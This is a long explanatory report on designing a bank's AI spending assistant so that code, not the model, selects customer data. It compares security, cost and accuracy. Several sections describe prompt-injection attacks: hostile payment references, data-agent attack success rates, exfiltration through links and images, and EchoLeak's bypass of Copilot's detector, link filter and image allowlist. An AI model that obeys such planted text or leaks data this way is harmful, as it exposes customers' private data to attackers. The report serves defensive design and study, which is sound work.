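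Some calls are wrong because of where a value came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an email tool whose message can pass every type check while containing customer data from a different task. To detect this, code would have to track where each value came from. In the bank's case, the model may choose "travel" because the customer mentioned a trip or because a merchant's name contained an instruction to choose it. The two calls are identical, so checking the call alone can't distinguish them.

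### Two vendors' designs

Vendors disagree about which controls matter most. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls the agent "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". The agent can request data freely, and the services that hold the data decide whether to refuse. Elastic keeps the database's structure away from the model and has code build every query. Both vendors are describing their own designs, and neither reports how often errors or attacks get through.

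In the AWS example, sales and finance staff use the same agent to access customer records. When a salesperson logs in, the identity service puts her department into a cryptographically signed token. The agent has no database access of its own. It exchanges her token for temporary credentials that last 15 minutes and give access only to the sales department's part of the customer records table. If a prompt injection causes the agent to request a finance record, the access policy blocks the request.

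This approach makes sense if nobody can foresee every question or find every bug in an agent. A check next to the data covers every tool that connects to it, including any added later. It also lets a company reuse the access rules it already maintains for its staff. Under the guidance that Help Net Security reports, an agent should likewise not be able to get a record that its user cannot get through the ordinary app. Most of the people who wrote that guidance work for AWS, so it is hardly independent support.

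The example also shows the approach's limits. For document search, AWS acknowledges that application code does the filtering by department, and suggests separate document stores for companies that need stricter isolation. Its sample tool for Salesforce, a customer-records service, accepts a text argument from the model but never uses it. Whatever the salesperson asks, the tool requests the ten deals with the latest closing dates among those she is allowed to see. The sample is in effect a handler, so it demonstrates access control well but doesn't show how an agent could choose among the permitted records.

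Elastic is mainly concerned with queries that the user is allowed to run but that the model writes badly. In its example, a shopper asks for cheap chocolate with no peanuts. The model only produces a short phrase, "cheap chocolate without peanuts". Code compares the phrase with rules that the shop's staff have written and tested. One rule turns "cheap" into a price limit, another restricts the search to chocolate, and a third excludes peanuts. The code then combines these conditions into a query. The model never receives the names of fields or categories, so it cannot put an invented one into the query.

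An access check would not help this shopper, because she is allowed to see every product, including those with peanuts. Stored rules also give the same result each time for the same phrase, and staff can inspect them when a search goes wrong. Elastic argues that models write queries unreliably, citing a Google model that got 70 to 80 per cent of queries right on a public benchmark. That figure is weak evidence about newer models, and Elastic gives no comparable figure for its own design.

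The model still chooses the phrase, which is a much looser parameter than a month. If the model shortens it to "cheap chocolate", no rule excludes the peanuts. Elastic writes in one place that the system generates no query when a phrase matches no rule, and in another that such requests go through to an ordinary search. The difference hardly matters for a shop's public catalogue, but a bank would have to insist on no query, because otherwise an unexpected phrase would bypass the limits.

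The two designs are compatible, and the bank's `payments` function uses both. Code writes the query, and row-level security restricts its results. If the bank had to build one first, it should build the access check, because showing a customer someone else's payments is far worse than showing her the wrong month of her own. But the access check alone would not give the bank least privilege.

### A small test of outside checks

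Ahmed's comparison of two agents on 21 questions offers some evidence of what checks outside the model achieve. The questions covered four access roles and two data sources, one for operations and one for compliance. The direct agent had no checks, while the staged agent had them and could also match names to records and decline to answer. A separate program determined the correct outcome for each question, which was sometimes a refusal.

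| Measure | Direct agent | Staged agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct outcomes | 43% | 95% |
| Authorisation violations | 7 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong answers | 8 | 0 |
| Correct refusals | 0% | 100% |
| Correct answers, where both agents answered | 90% | 90% |
| Time per answered question | 0.402 ms | 0.351 ms |

The rise from 43 to 95 per cent is a change from nine to twenty correct responses on a test of only 21 questions. The figures fit a test in which both agents answered ten questions and got nine right, and the other eleven called for a refusal or a clarifying question. The direct agent had no way to refuse, so it failed all eleven by design. Ahmed likewise attributes the gains to "behavior the baseline cannot express".

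The experiment also probably did not involve a language model. The questions came already parsed, the paper names no model, and each answer took less than half a millisecond. A call to a large model normally takes hundreds of times longer. The experiment shows that the checks blocked the requests they were written to block, on a small set of synthetic data. That is useful to know, and the equal 90 per cent results suggest that the checks did not make ordinary answers worse. But the experiment cannot show how often a real model would choose the wrong month, or whether letting a model choose parameters within limits is safer than letting it query freely.

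### Planning before reading

With bounded parameters, the model usually reads the result of one call before it makes the next. This is useful because the April totals point to travel. It is also risky because merchants choose their own names, and a name worded as an instruction could reach the model just as it decides what to request next. The limits would still confine the model to the 84 permitted calls, but the merchant could influence which one it makes.

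A designer can remove this influence by having the model write the whole retrieval plan before it reads any data. Chow and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, as a forerunner. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter then runs it. Data from outside can fill the program's variables but cannot change its steps. For the bank, the plan might be:

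```
march  = payments("March", "all")
april  = payments("April", "all")
c      = the category that rose most from march to april
detail = payments("April", c)
describe(march, april, detail)
```

The third line finds that travel rose most, so the data affect the last request, but only by supplying the value of `c`. A merchant's name cannot cause another call. The model that writes the final description reads the payments but has no tools. The planning model needs a new context for a follow-up question so that it never sees the payments.

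Chow and colleagues built a system called Baya that applies this idea to websites. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the site's operations, but has no access to the site. It writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses. A separate process then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the model can revise it up to three times, using error messages that contain no content from the site.

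They compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after reading the result of the last. One used only a web browser, and the other could also call the same site operations as Baya. The tests used copies of real kinds of website, including an online shop and a forum, and several models:

| | Baya | Agent with browser and site operations | Agent with browser only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
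| Prompt injections that influenced the agent | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Time per task | 327 s | 87 s | 60 s |
| Model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

The injection rates for the two ordinary agents are averages of how often an attack affected their behaviour at all. Attackers achieved their final goal in only one of the 12 combinations of ordinary agent, model and website, where they succeeded in 5.6 per cent of attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent that had both the browser and the site operations was never diverted. Baya's injection rate of zero is still more reassuring than a rate of zero for an ordinary agent, because Baya's design gives a reason to expect the same result against untried attacks.

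The more restricted agent also completed more tasks. Chow and colleagues suggest this is because models are good at writing complete programs and make more mistakes when they choose one step at a time. The lead over the better of the two ordinary agents ranged from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The form of the plan also mattered. An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans in a restricted format instead of Python, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 its average success rate across the four sites was 66.9 per cent, compared with 82.4 for the Python version. A bank that allows only very simple plans may therefore lose some of the benefit.

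Few bank customers would wait five and a half minutes for an explanation of a bill. But the bank's plans would be much shorter than Baya's programs, and code could reuse them for common questions. Preparing the operations may be the bigger burden. Chow and colleagues had to build and document them by hand for each site, and someone has to update them when the site changes. The bank has to describe only one function, and it controls both that function and the database.

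Baya's security claim covers which operations the agent performs. It does not cover false or manipulative content that changes the result of a permitted task, such as a seller's text that leads the agent to buy a counterfeit. This gap was small in the tests, because in 98.2 per cent of runs no model read any content from the website. At the bank, a model reads the payments every time it describes them, so a merchant's name could distort the description, even though it could not trigger another request.

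A plan written in advance also can't cover every task. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from her boss and do whatever it says. They cite an analysis, by some of the same researchers, that found no such tasks in WebArena, the benchmark they used, but people's real requests are less predictable. The bank customer might ask the agent to look through her April payments and investigate anything strange. Until a model has read those payments, nobody can say which earlier months are worth checking. A plan written beforehand would have to request all 12, which the limit of three calls would prevent.

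## Which attacks and leaks does the separation stop?

A model that can choose which data to retrieve when it investigates a strange payment can also follow an attacker's suggestion about what to retrieve. Having the backend choose the data prevents some attacks and limits the damage from others, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the backend's own code.

### Requests for another person's data

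A customer might ask the bank's app for her neighbour's payments, perhaps claiming to work for the bank or hiding the request in a long message about something else. The attempt fails with both backend selection and bounded parameters, because code supplies the session identity.

With free querying, the data a user can reach depends on the agent's database account. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Agents Under Attack* that many organisations connect their agent through one shared account, which can read far more than most of its users are allowed to. The database then cannot distinguish between users, so a user can reach tables that her own login would never open. Row-level security, or a connection that uses each person's own credentials, prevents this. The bank could then let a model write queries without exposing other customers, but it would be relying on the access rules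 alone, whereas a handler's query also contains its own condition on the customer number.

### Six data agents under attack

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks on six data agents, which are LLM agents that answer questions by writing and running their own database queries and code. Four were open-source projects, and two were commercial services from Databricks and Google's BigQuery.

The researchers identified eight weaknesses and turned them into 14 attack techniques. A model then adapted each technique to the tables and columns of benchmark databases, which produced 25 test attacks per technique and 350 in all. The attacker could plant text in the data or send requests as an ordinary user, but could not alter the model, the agent's code or its policies. Including reruns of one agent with three other models, the study comprised 3,075 tests. These are the success rates for six of the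 techniques:

| Attack | Four open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted program code that the agent runs | 16–68% | 0% | Not tested |
| Planted claims about the user's access rights | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Protected values that a user works out from several permitted queries | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Protected values that the agent works out from one broad request | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |
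| A false rule in a document that conflicts with the database | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
| A request that sends the agent down many useless paths | 4–68% | 76% | 16% |

What counted as a successful attack depended on the attacker's aim. An attempt to cause a forbidden action or disclosure succeeded if it had any unauthorised effect. An attempt to falsify a figure succeeded if it brought the answer within 10 per cent of the attacker's number. An attempt to waste resources succeeded if it used more than five times the tokens or time of a normal request.

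Each of the 14 techniques succeeded against at least one agent. Changing the model helped only partly. When the researchers ran the open-source agent DB-GPT with different models, planted database commands succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2, 44 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48 per cent with GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek did worst on most of the other techniques. Databricks' agent blocked nearly every attempt at a forbidden action, often citing a policy. But when a planted document contradicted the database, both commercial agents usually accepted the document.

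Each percentage is based on 25 attempts, so 4 per cent means one success. The low end of the open-source range makes the agents look safer than they are, because one of the four, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database. Wang and colleagues also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined attacker would refine an attack after it failed.

The study did not include a system with backend selection, but several of its techniques would not work in one. If the model writes no queries or code, planted code cannot run and a request cannot set off an enormous search. In one test, an agent was unresponsive for 30 minutes because of a query that combined two tables of 13.8 million rows each. A programmer can measure the resources a handler's query needs before any customer uses it. The model may still believe the false rule in any of the designs if a handler puts the planted document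 in the context. Wang and colleagues recommend explicit rules about which source takes priority when two conflict. They also advise developers to treat a connected database as a possible source of attacks, to limit the resources a request can use and to track what an agent discloses over a whole session.

### Hostile text in the selected data

The bank's own records can contain an attack. Suppose a handler returns the customer's recent payments with their references, and a stranger has sent her £1 with a reference containing instructions for the model. The code correctly includes this payment, because it is recent and belongs to the right customer. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, traces the vulnerability to developers who put their own instructions and untrusted text in one prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated them. The bank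 makes this mistake if it trusts the model's description because it trusts the query that fetched the data.

The hostile reference cannot add anything to the selected data, but it can change what the model writes about that data. The model might omit a fraudulent payment, describe it as a refund, or tell the customer to ring the fraudster's telephone number. The last may be the most dangerous, because the number would appear in the bank's own app and the customer has little reason to doubt it.

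Simon Willison assumes that anyone who gets text into the context controls everything the model writes and every tool call it can make. This is pessimistic, since many injections fail, but sensible for a security review. Under this assumption, the attacker controls only the description if the backend selects the data. If the model can set bounded parameters, the attacker also controls the next permitted call. If the model can query freely, the attacker can also run any query that the access rights allow.

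The text also stays in the records. Invicti, a security vendor, points out that an injection in a stored document collection affects every later session that reads from it. A single £1 payment could distort the customer's summaries for as long as the handler's date range includes it.

The simplest remedy is to drop free-text fields, as the comparison handler does. For a list of payments, code can come close to this by leaving out the reference and replacing each merchant's name with an entry from a list that the bank maintains. Code can still print the references for the customer in the table beside the description, without showing them to the model.

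Some questions can't be answered without the text. If the customer asks which payments were for her sister's wedding, the payment references may be the only clue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "map-reduce" pattern for such cases. A separate model call reads each payment and may return only a value from a fixed list, here "yes" or "no". Code then collects the payments marked "yes". A malicious reference can cause its own payment to be wrongly included or excluded, but it cannot affect any other payment.

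Limiting the length of the text is weaker protection than allowing only a fixed list of answers, because an attacker can still choose the words. For a programming agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting names taken from untrusted documents to 30 characters. Willison wondered whether a creative attacker could still do harm within that limit.

### Hostile text in the question

The user's message can also contain an injection, either because the user is the attacker or because they pasted in text from a malicious website without realising what it contained. Two of the patterns in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper address this. In the action-selector pattern, the model never reads the result of the action it picks. In context minimisation, the system deletes the user's message before a model describes the result.

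In one example of context minimisation, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tells it to give her a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for the latest offers. The software then removes her message, so the model describes the offers without her instruction in its input.

In their customer-service case, the furniture shop's chatbot, they consider hostile text in the shop's own documents unlikely unless the chatbot reads product reviews, because employees write those documents and the company could presumably find out who was responsible. They worry more about users' messages. A customer tricked into pasting a hostile prompt could leak her personal data through a link, and a prankster could get the chatbot to disparage the shop and publish a screenshot. The strict solution is to accept only requests on the fixed list and return the results directly.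 If the shop wants a model to word the results, it can give the model a cleaned-up version of the request without the customer's message.

The bank's text box can work in the same way. "Why is my bill higher?" selects the comparison handler, and the describing call receives only the handler's name and its data. Willison was slightly unsure how the pattern was meant to work, but thought it should succeed if the returned data cannot include the user's original text. A bank would have to check this condition, because customers can write references on their own transfers, and the returned data might include them.

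The second case is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the leaflets as trustworthy because the pharmaceutical industry is heavily regulated. The danger is that a user gets the chatbot to say something the law forbids, such as a comment on a competitor's drug or medical advice that the leaflet does not contain. In their safer design, the model only finds the relevant passages, and software displays them. In a more user-friendly version, the model summarises those passages without seeing the question.

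This ensures that the displayed passages come from the leaflet. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a user can still manipulate the search so that the model leaves out contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug. The answer would still quote the leaflet word for word, but it could be dangerous. Under backend selection, a handler could display the contraindications every time, regardless of which passages the model selected. Answers would be longer, but the user could no longer remove the warning.

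In the diagnosis case, a patient describes her symptoms and the model summarises them to search a medical database. If the search finds nothing suitable, the model asks a doctor. Finally, it explains the result to the patient. Deleting the patient's message before this last step does not fully protect the explanation, because the model may have copied an injection into its summary. Deleting the summary as well protects the explanation, but then the model cannot respond to anything the patient said. Either way, her message can still distort the summary and therefore the search.

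In the strictest version described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model records the symptoms in fixed fields with no open-ended text, so its output is limited to bounded parameters. They say this leaves no room for an injection in the summary. A hostile message can still make the model record the wrong symptom, which may lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it cannot pass an instruction to the next step.

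### Data carried out through links and images

A distorted description harms the person who reads it. An attacker who wants the data also needs a way to get them out. A tool that opens web pages can do this, because a web address can contain data and the server at that address records every request. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), Rall, Bauer and colleagues at Smart Labs AI, Open Hippo and the University of Augsburg tested how often attackers can trick models into leaking data this way.

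The researchers tested an agent that could search a company's internal documents and open web pages. The documents contained a secret about a fictional project. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post. The post contained instructions, invisible to a human reader, to look up the secret and send it to a server the researchers controlled. They wrote 89 versions of the instructions and tried each in 12 forms, some of them disguised or translated, making 1,068 attempts per model. The agent's only defence was the model's own training.

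Attack success rates ranged from 72.4 per cent with Grok 4 to zero with several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. Model size was a poor predictor of these rates. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters leaked the secret in 28.3 per cent of attempts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion, did so in 1.0 per cent. Disguising the instructions usually made them less effective, and some of the most successful versions used tricks that had been public since 2023. Rall and colleagues attribute the low rates of OpenAI's models to training that ranks instructions by their source.

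The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well resist these particular texts. Each attempt also ran only once, while a real attacker can try again. The attack works only if an agent that has read hostile text can still look up the secret and send it somewhere, so a designer can get more lasting protection by removing those abilities. With backend selection, hostile text cannot trigger a lookup, and a describing call without tools cannot open a web page.

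A model without tools can still leak data through the user's own software. Many applications turn web addresses in a model's answer into clickable links, and load images from addresses that the model has written. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. A hostile email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, though the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon responded to a similar weakness in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

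EchoLeak, another Copilot flaw, could leak data without the user clicking anything. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When she later asked Copilot about something else, its normal retrieval could add the email to the context alongside internal material. The email's instructions made Copilot put confidential details into an image's address, and her software sent those details out when it tried to load the image.

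Copilot had three relevant defences: an injection detector, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of sites from which images could load. The email's wording got past the detector, and the filter missed the kind of link the email used. The list did not help because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

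Backend selection alone would not have prevented EchoLeak. If a handler had supplied recent emails and internal documents together, an instruction in the attacker's email could have made the model leak secrets from that data, but not fetch more. For the bank, the comparison handler would limit such a leak to six totals, while the `payments` function could supply up to three months of payments per question. With free querying, the attacker could try to get everything the access rights allow.

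Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outside senders apart from internal documents. Microsoft now offers a version of this. Administrators can stop Copilot from using external emails as source material, but the setting is off by default (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). This is probably because many employees need answers about emails from clients.

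Similar flaws have turned up since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which a hostile email could make ChatGPT's research agent collect data from a connected Gmail inbox and send them to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, June 2026) reports another Copilot flaw, which exposed company files and login codes.

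The bank can avoid this cycle of filters and workarounds by displaying the model's answer as plain text, so that web addresses don't become links and images don't load. If the customer needs a link to her April statement, code can add it from a list of the bank's own pages. This takes almost no effort, and it works equally well with bounded parameters and free querying, provided the agent has no other tool that can send data out. The customer can still read the fraudster's telephone number and dial it.

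### Inference from permitted answers

Several answers may each be permitted and still reveal a protected fact together. Suppose an employer's agent may report average salaries for groups but never an individual's salary. The average for a team of six is £50,000. For the same team without one member, Dana, it is £48,000. Dana's salary is therefore:

6 × £50,000 − 5 × £48,000 = £300,000 − £240,000 = £60,000

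Both queries pass an access check, because the user may see both averages. Requiring at least five members per group does not help, since both groups are large enough. Rounding the averages to the nearest £1,000 helps only a little. The team's total could then be anywhere from £297,000 to £303,000, and the total without Dana from £237,500 to £242,500, so her salary is still known to be between £54,500 and £65,500.

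A user can exclude Dana without naming her. If she is the only member of the Leeds team who joined this year, one query can cover everyone in Leeds and another can cover only those who joined earlier. So bounded parameters can leak information even when each one looks harmless, but they at least let a designer compare the permitted groups in pairs. A function with 84 possible calls has 84 × 83 ÷ 2 = 3,486 pairs, which a program can check quickly, although combinations of three or more answers may also reveal something. With free querying, nobody can list all the groups in advance.

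A fixed handler that reports only the team's average gives the user no second group to subtract. But it can still leak a person's pay over time. If Dana leaves in May and nobody else's pay changes, the handler reports £50,000 in April and £48,000 in June, and any colleague who remembers both figures can work out Dana's pay. The employer could publish the average once a year, or withhold it until several people have joined or left.

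Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind. In their example, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without one region that has a single taxpayer. The attacks succeeded against all four open-source agents and occasionally against the commercial ones. In some tests, the user gave the agent only a broad task, and the agent itself broke it into permitted queries and combined the results.

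The usual controls are badly suited to this problem because they check one query at a time. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, ranks inference from combined answers and inference across sessions as the two least-protected risks. Of the controls it reviews, only information-flow control covers both. This control labels data, as *SPA* does, and restricts where labelled data may go. The survey also discusses differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the likely answers. It lets a system add up the privacy lost over many answers, but makes each answer less accurate.

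Sometimes an attacker can collect private data without any arithmetic, just by asking repeated questions. According to *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026), earlier researchers reconstructed private documents from retrieval systems by sending many crafted questions. Data behind an agent's tool are harder to extract, because the model first has to choose that tool and write suitable search values. These steps slow an attacker down but don't limit how much data they can extract. At the bank, an attacker can collect a whole year of payments with four questions, even with the cap on calls.

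### Faulty backend code

All of these protections depend on correct code. In January 2026, Microsoft identified a bug that let Copilot Chat summarise emails with a confidential label, although companies had set policies to exclude them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that the fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. The code selected emails that it should have skipped, with no attacker involved and no unusual behaviour from the model. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* notes that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the bug affected.

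In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft says that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is a fair point about access rights, but the companies had asked to keep certain emails away from Copilot even when the employee could open them. The unchanged-prompt test checks whether such emails are kept out. A tester alters the text of a confidential draft, asks for the same summary and compares the two prompts. This would have revealed the bug if the test emails had included drafts or sent items as well as inbox messages.

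Excluding data can also fail without a bug. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file's "Highly Confidential" label may have no effect on Copilot if nobody has written a rule to enforce it. An administrator who checks only the labels would think the files were safe.

A mistake in the identity check is worse. Scogo's *The demo lies* describes an assistant that answers questions about data belonging to several client organisations. The model turns each question into a small plan, and code writes the query from it. Just before the query runs, code adds a filter that restricts it to the user's organisation, so no wording of a question can remove the filter. But for a time, the user's role in a request took priority over the user's organisation, so an administrator at one client could read every client's records.

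Scogo also found a less noticeable fault in how its code matched names. A user asked how many machines had "Manage Engine" installed, but the database spelled it "ManageEngine". The assistant reported none, although 2,062 of the organisation's 2,063 machines had it. People tend to question an answer of zero less than a strange total, because zero looks ordinary.

Backend selection has no inherent advantage against such bugs, and it may create more opportunities for them. A bank with eight handlers has eight queries in which a programmer can forget to filter by customer number. Applying the filter in one place, as Scogo does, reduces that risk, and row-level security provides a second check. But fixed code usually produces the same fault for the same request, so a tester can reproduce the bug and confirm the repair. This is much harder when a model writes a different query each time.

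### What the security bodies recommend

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of risks for applications that use LLMs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first again in the 4 August 2026 edition, even though OWASP has relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking is based partly on practitioners' judgement, so it does not measure how often attacks happen. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, disclosure of sensitive information comes second and excessive agency, which covers agents with too much freedom to act, comes third.

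Backend selection is relevant to all three. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists checks on the model's output and least-privilege access to tools among OWASP's remedies. Fixed handlers are a strict form of least privilege, and displaying output as plain text is a simple way to control it.

The NCSC expects some injections to succeed. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency wants developers to treat models as "confusable deputies", meaning programs that act with someone else's authority and that an outsider can mislead. Developers should therefore limit what a misled model's output can do. *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025), a summary of the NCSC's post, adds that a model's privileges should depend on the source of the data it is processing. It also recommends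 marking untrusted text and monitoring the system. At the bank, a model that has read a stranger's payment reference should therefore have fewer powers than one that has read only totals.

The table compares the three designs on each threat. It assumes that code supplies the session identity to every handler and function, and that the application displays links and images unless stated otherwise.

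| Threat | Backend selection | Bounded parameters | Free querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for another person's data | Session identity stops it | Session identity stops it | Depends on the access rights of the agent's database account |
| Hostile text in retrieved data | Can distort the description but cannot fetch more | Can also influence the next permitted call | Can influence any query within the access rights |
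| Data leave through links or images | Only selected data can leave; plain-text display closes this route | Reachable data can leave; plain-text display closes this route | Anything within the access rights can leave; plain-text display closes this route |
| Inference from several answers | Possible if fixed answers overlap or change over time | Possible if permitted groups overlap | Hardest to prevent, because nobody can list the queries in advance |
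| Faulty backend code | Remains; testers can check each handler | Remains; testers can check each permitted call if there are few | Remains; an error in the access rules can expose the most data |

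## How much usefulness does it cost?

The comparison handler is safe largely because it does so little, and the bank's customers will notice that some of their questions go unanswered. The bank also has to write and maintain a handler for every kind of question it wants to cover. In return, each answer is cheaper, faster and easier to reproduce.

### What the bank gives up

Suppose a customer asks whether she spends more at weekends. The bank holds every date and amount needed, and a model with access to them could probably work it out. But none of the eight handlers groups payments by day of the week, so the app has to decline.

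Follow-up questions cause a similar problem. The list of April payments is enough to answer "Which trip was that?", but she may then ask whether the trip cost more than last summer's. That requires travel payments from the previous August, which a handler for recent payments does not fetch. A programmer can add a handler for last summer, but other customers will ask about other periods, such as Christmas.

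The programmer can anticipate some follow-up questions by supplying more data at the start. The comparison handler could send all 40 payments from March and April along with the six totals. But if only one customer in ten asks about a particular payment, the other nine requests send the model 40 merchant names it doesn't need. The bank pays for the extra tokens, and any hostile merchant name reaches the model. The extra data may not reduce accuracy. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, reports that models given all the material in a long context have beaten retrieval by 3.6 to 13.1 per cent on average, at a much higher price.

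Handlers also take work to write and maintain. Each needs its own query and tests, and if the bank later splits travel into flights and hotels, someone has to update every handler that groups payments by category. The number of queries may be manageable. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) found that a few hundred templates cover the vast majority of the SQL queries it examined, and one bank's app should need far fewer. But a template has blanks for values, as the `payments` function does, so replacing one template could take many handlers.

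### What the bank gets in return

The comparison handler triggers one model call with a packet of nearly constant size, so the bank can estimate the cost before launch. An agent's cost is harder to predict because it depends on the question's complexity and the agent's behavior, as *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) points out. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on automating technical operations, gives a rough scale of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens for a task that agents direct and 1,000 to 5,000 for a task with fixed steps, in which a model only interprets or classifies. The bank's handler has the fixed-step structure.

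Answers also take longer with more retrieval steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* reports that Adaptive-RAG, which sorts questions by difficulty, took 0.35 seconds per question without retrieval, 3.08 with one retrieval step and 27.18 with several. Newer systems will have different times, but several model calls in sequence still take longer than one.

Repeatability matters most when a customer complains. If the records haven't changed, staff can rerun the handler and get the same totals the model received, although the model may word its description differently. An agent may choose different tools or a different order of steps each time, even with identical instructions and data. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a remedy in which code checks the agent's plan before any tool call and rejects it if it does not follow a set format. This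 removed all the measured variation, and the agents completed more tasks. For work whose stages are known in advance, *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) also favours a fixed sequence, because it makes debugging and cost control easier.

### The case for searching again

Advocates of model-led retrieval point out that people often ask incomplete questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the answer to a complex question is rarely in one passage, so each search should build on what the last one found. Unlike a fixed pipeline, which passes on whatever it finds, the agent described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the question into parts, judges whether the results are sufficient, and rewrites the query or tries another source if they are not.

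At the bank, the customer might ask what her whole trip cost. April's travel payments include a flight out and a hotel, but no flight home. An agent could notice the gap, request March's travel payments and find the £120 flight home, which she had booked early. A handler that retrieved only April's payments would give her a total £120 too low.

*AgenticRAG* (2026) found large benefits from using an agent for hard document searches. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching a question to the right document takes some reasoning, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.6 per cent for ranking relevant documents first, compared with 8.4 per cent for a single search. It used 2.6 times as many tokens. On FinanceBench, which asks about long company filings, the agent answered 92 per cent of questions correctly but used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search. When the researchers gave the model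 the right evidence directly, it scored 94 per cent, which is roughly what a perfect handler would achieve. The agent came within two points of that without anyone having to foresee the questions.

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, found a more even contest. Their fixed pipeline decided whether a question needed a search, rewrote it, retrieved documents and used a small model to re-rank them. Their agent could choose whether to search, what to search for and whether to search again. They used GPT-4o and several Qwen3 models, and tested different steps on different datasets:

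| Step tested | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deciding whether to search: finance questions | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding whether to search: English grammar questions | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to search: claims to check against Wikipedia | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Finding documents after rewriting the question: four datasets | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the list of documents: two datasets | 49.5 | 43.9 |

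All the scores are out of 100. The first three combine missed and unnecessary searches, and the last two reward relevant documents near the top of the list. The agent's low score on Wikipedia claims seems to come from missed searches, since it retrieved documents for only 49.3 per cent of the claims that needed them. (Ferrazzi and colleagues blame unnecessary searches, but those would not lower that figure.)

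The agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long. It also made little use of its main advantage, the ability to search again. It did so in only 10 per cent of cases, and on average 53 per cent of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. A stronger model might search again more often. The agent in *AgenticRAG* made between four and five tool calls per question.

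More searching eventually stops improving accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found that accuracy rose reliably up to about three searches. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.2 per cent with one search and 86.1 with two. The bank's limit of three calls per question may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on questions of that kind. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a study in which small models repeated nearly identical queries, and forcing them to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy.

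*Archi* (2026) reports a similar result from an assistant for operations staff at the CMS physics experiment, where agentic retrieval gave better answers than a single search but took longer.

These comparisons leave out some of the work that fixed designs require. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) tuned its fixed workflows by having people try variations by hand, which it calls "graduate student descent". The tests also differ from the bank's task. In the usual tests, the evidence is a sentence or two in a collection that never changes, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* notes. A bank answers many questions by calculating totals from records that change daily, so experiments with databases are more relevant.

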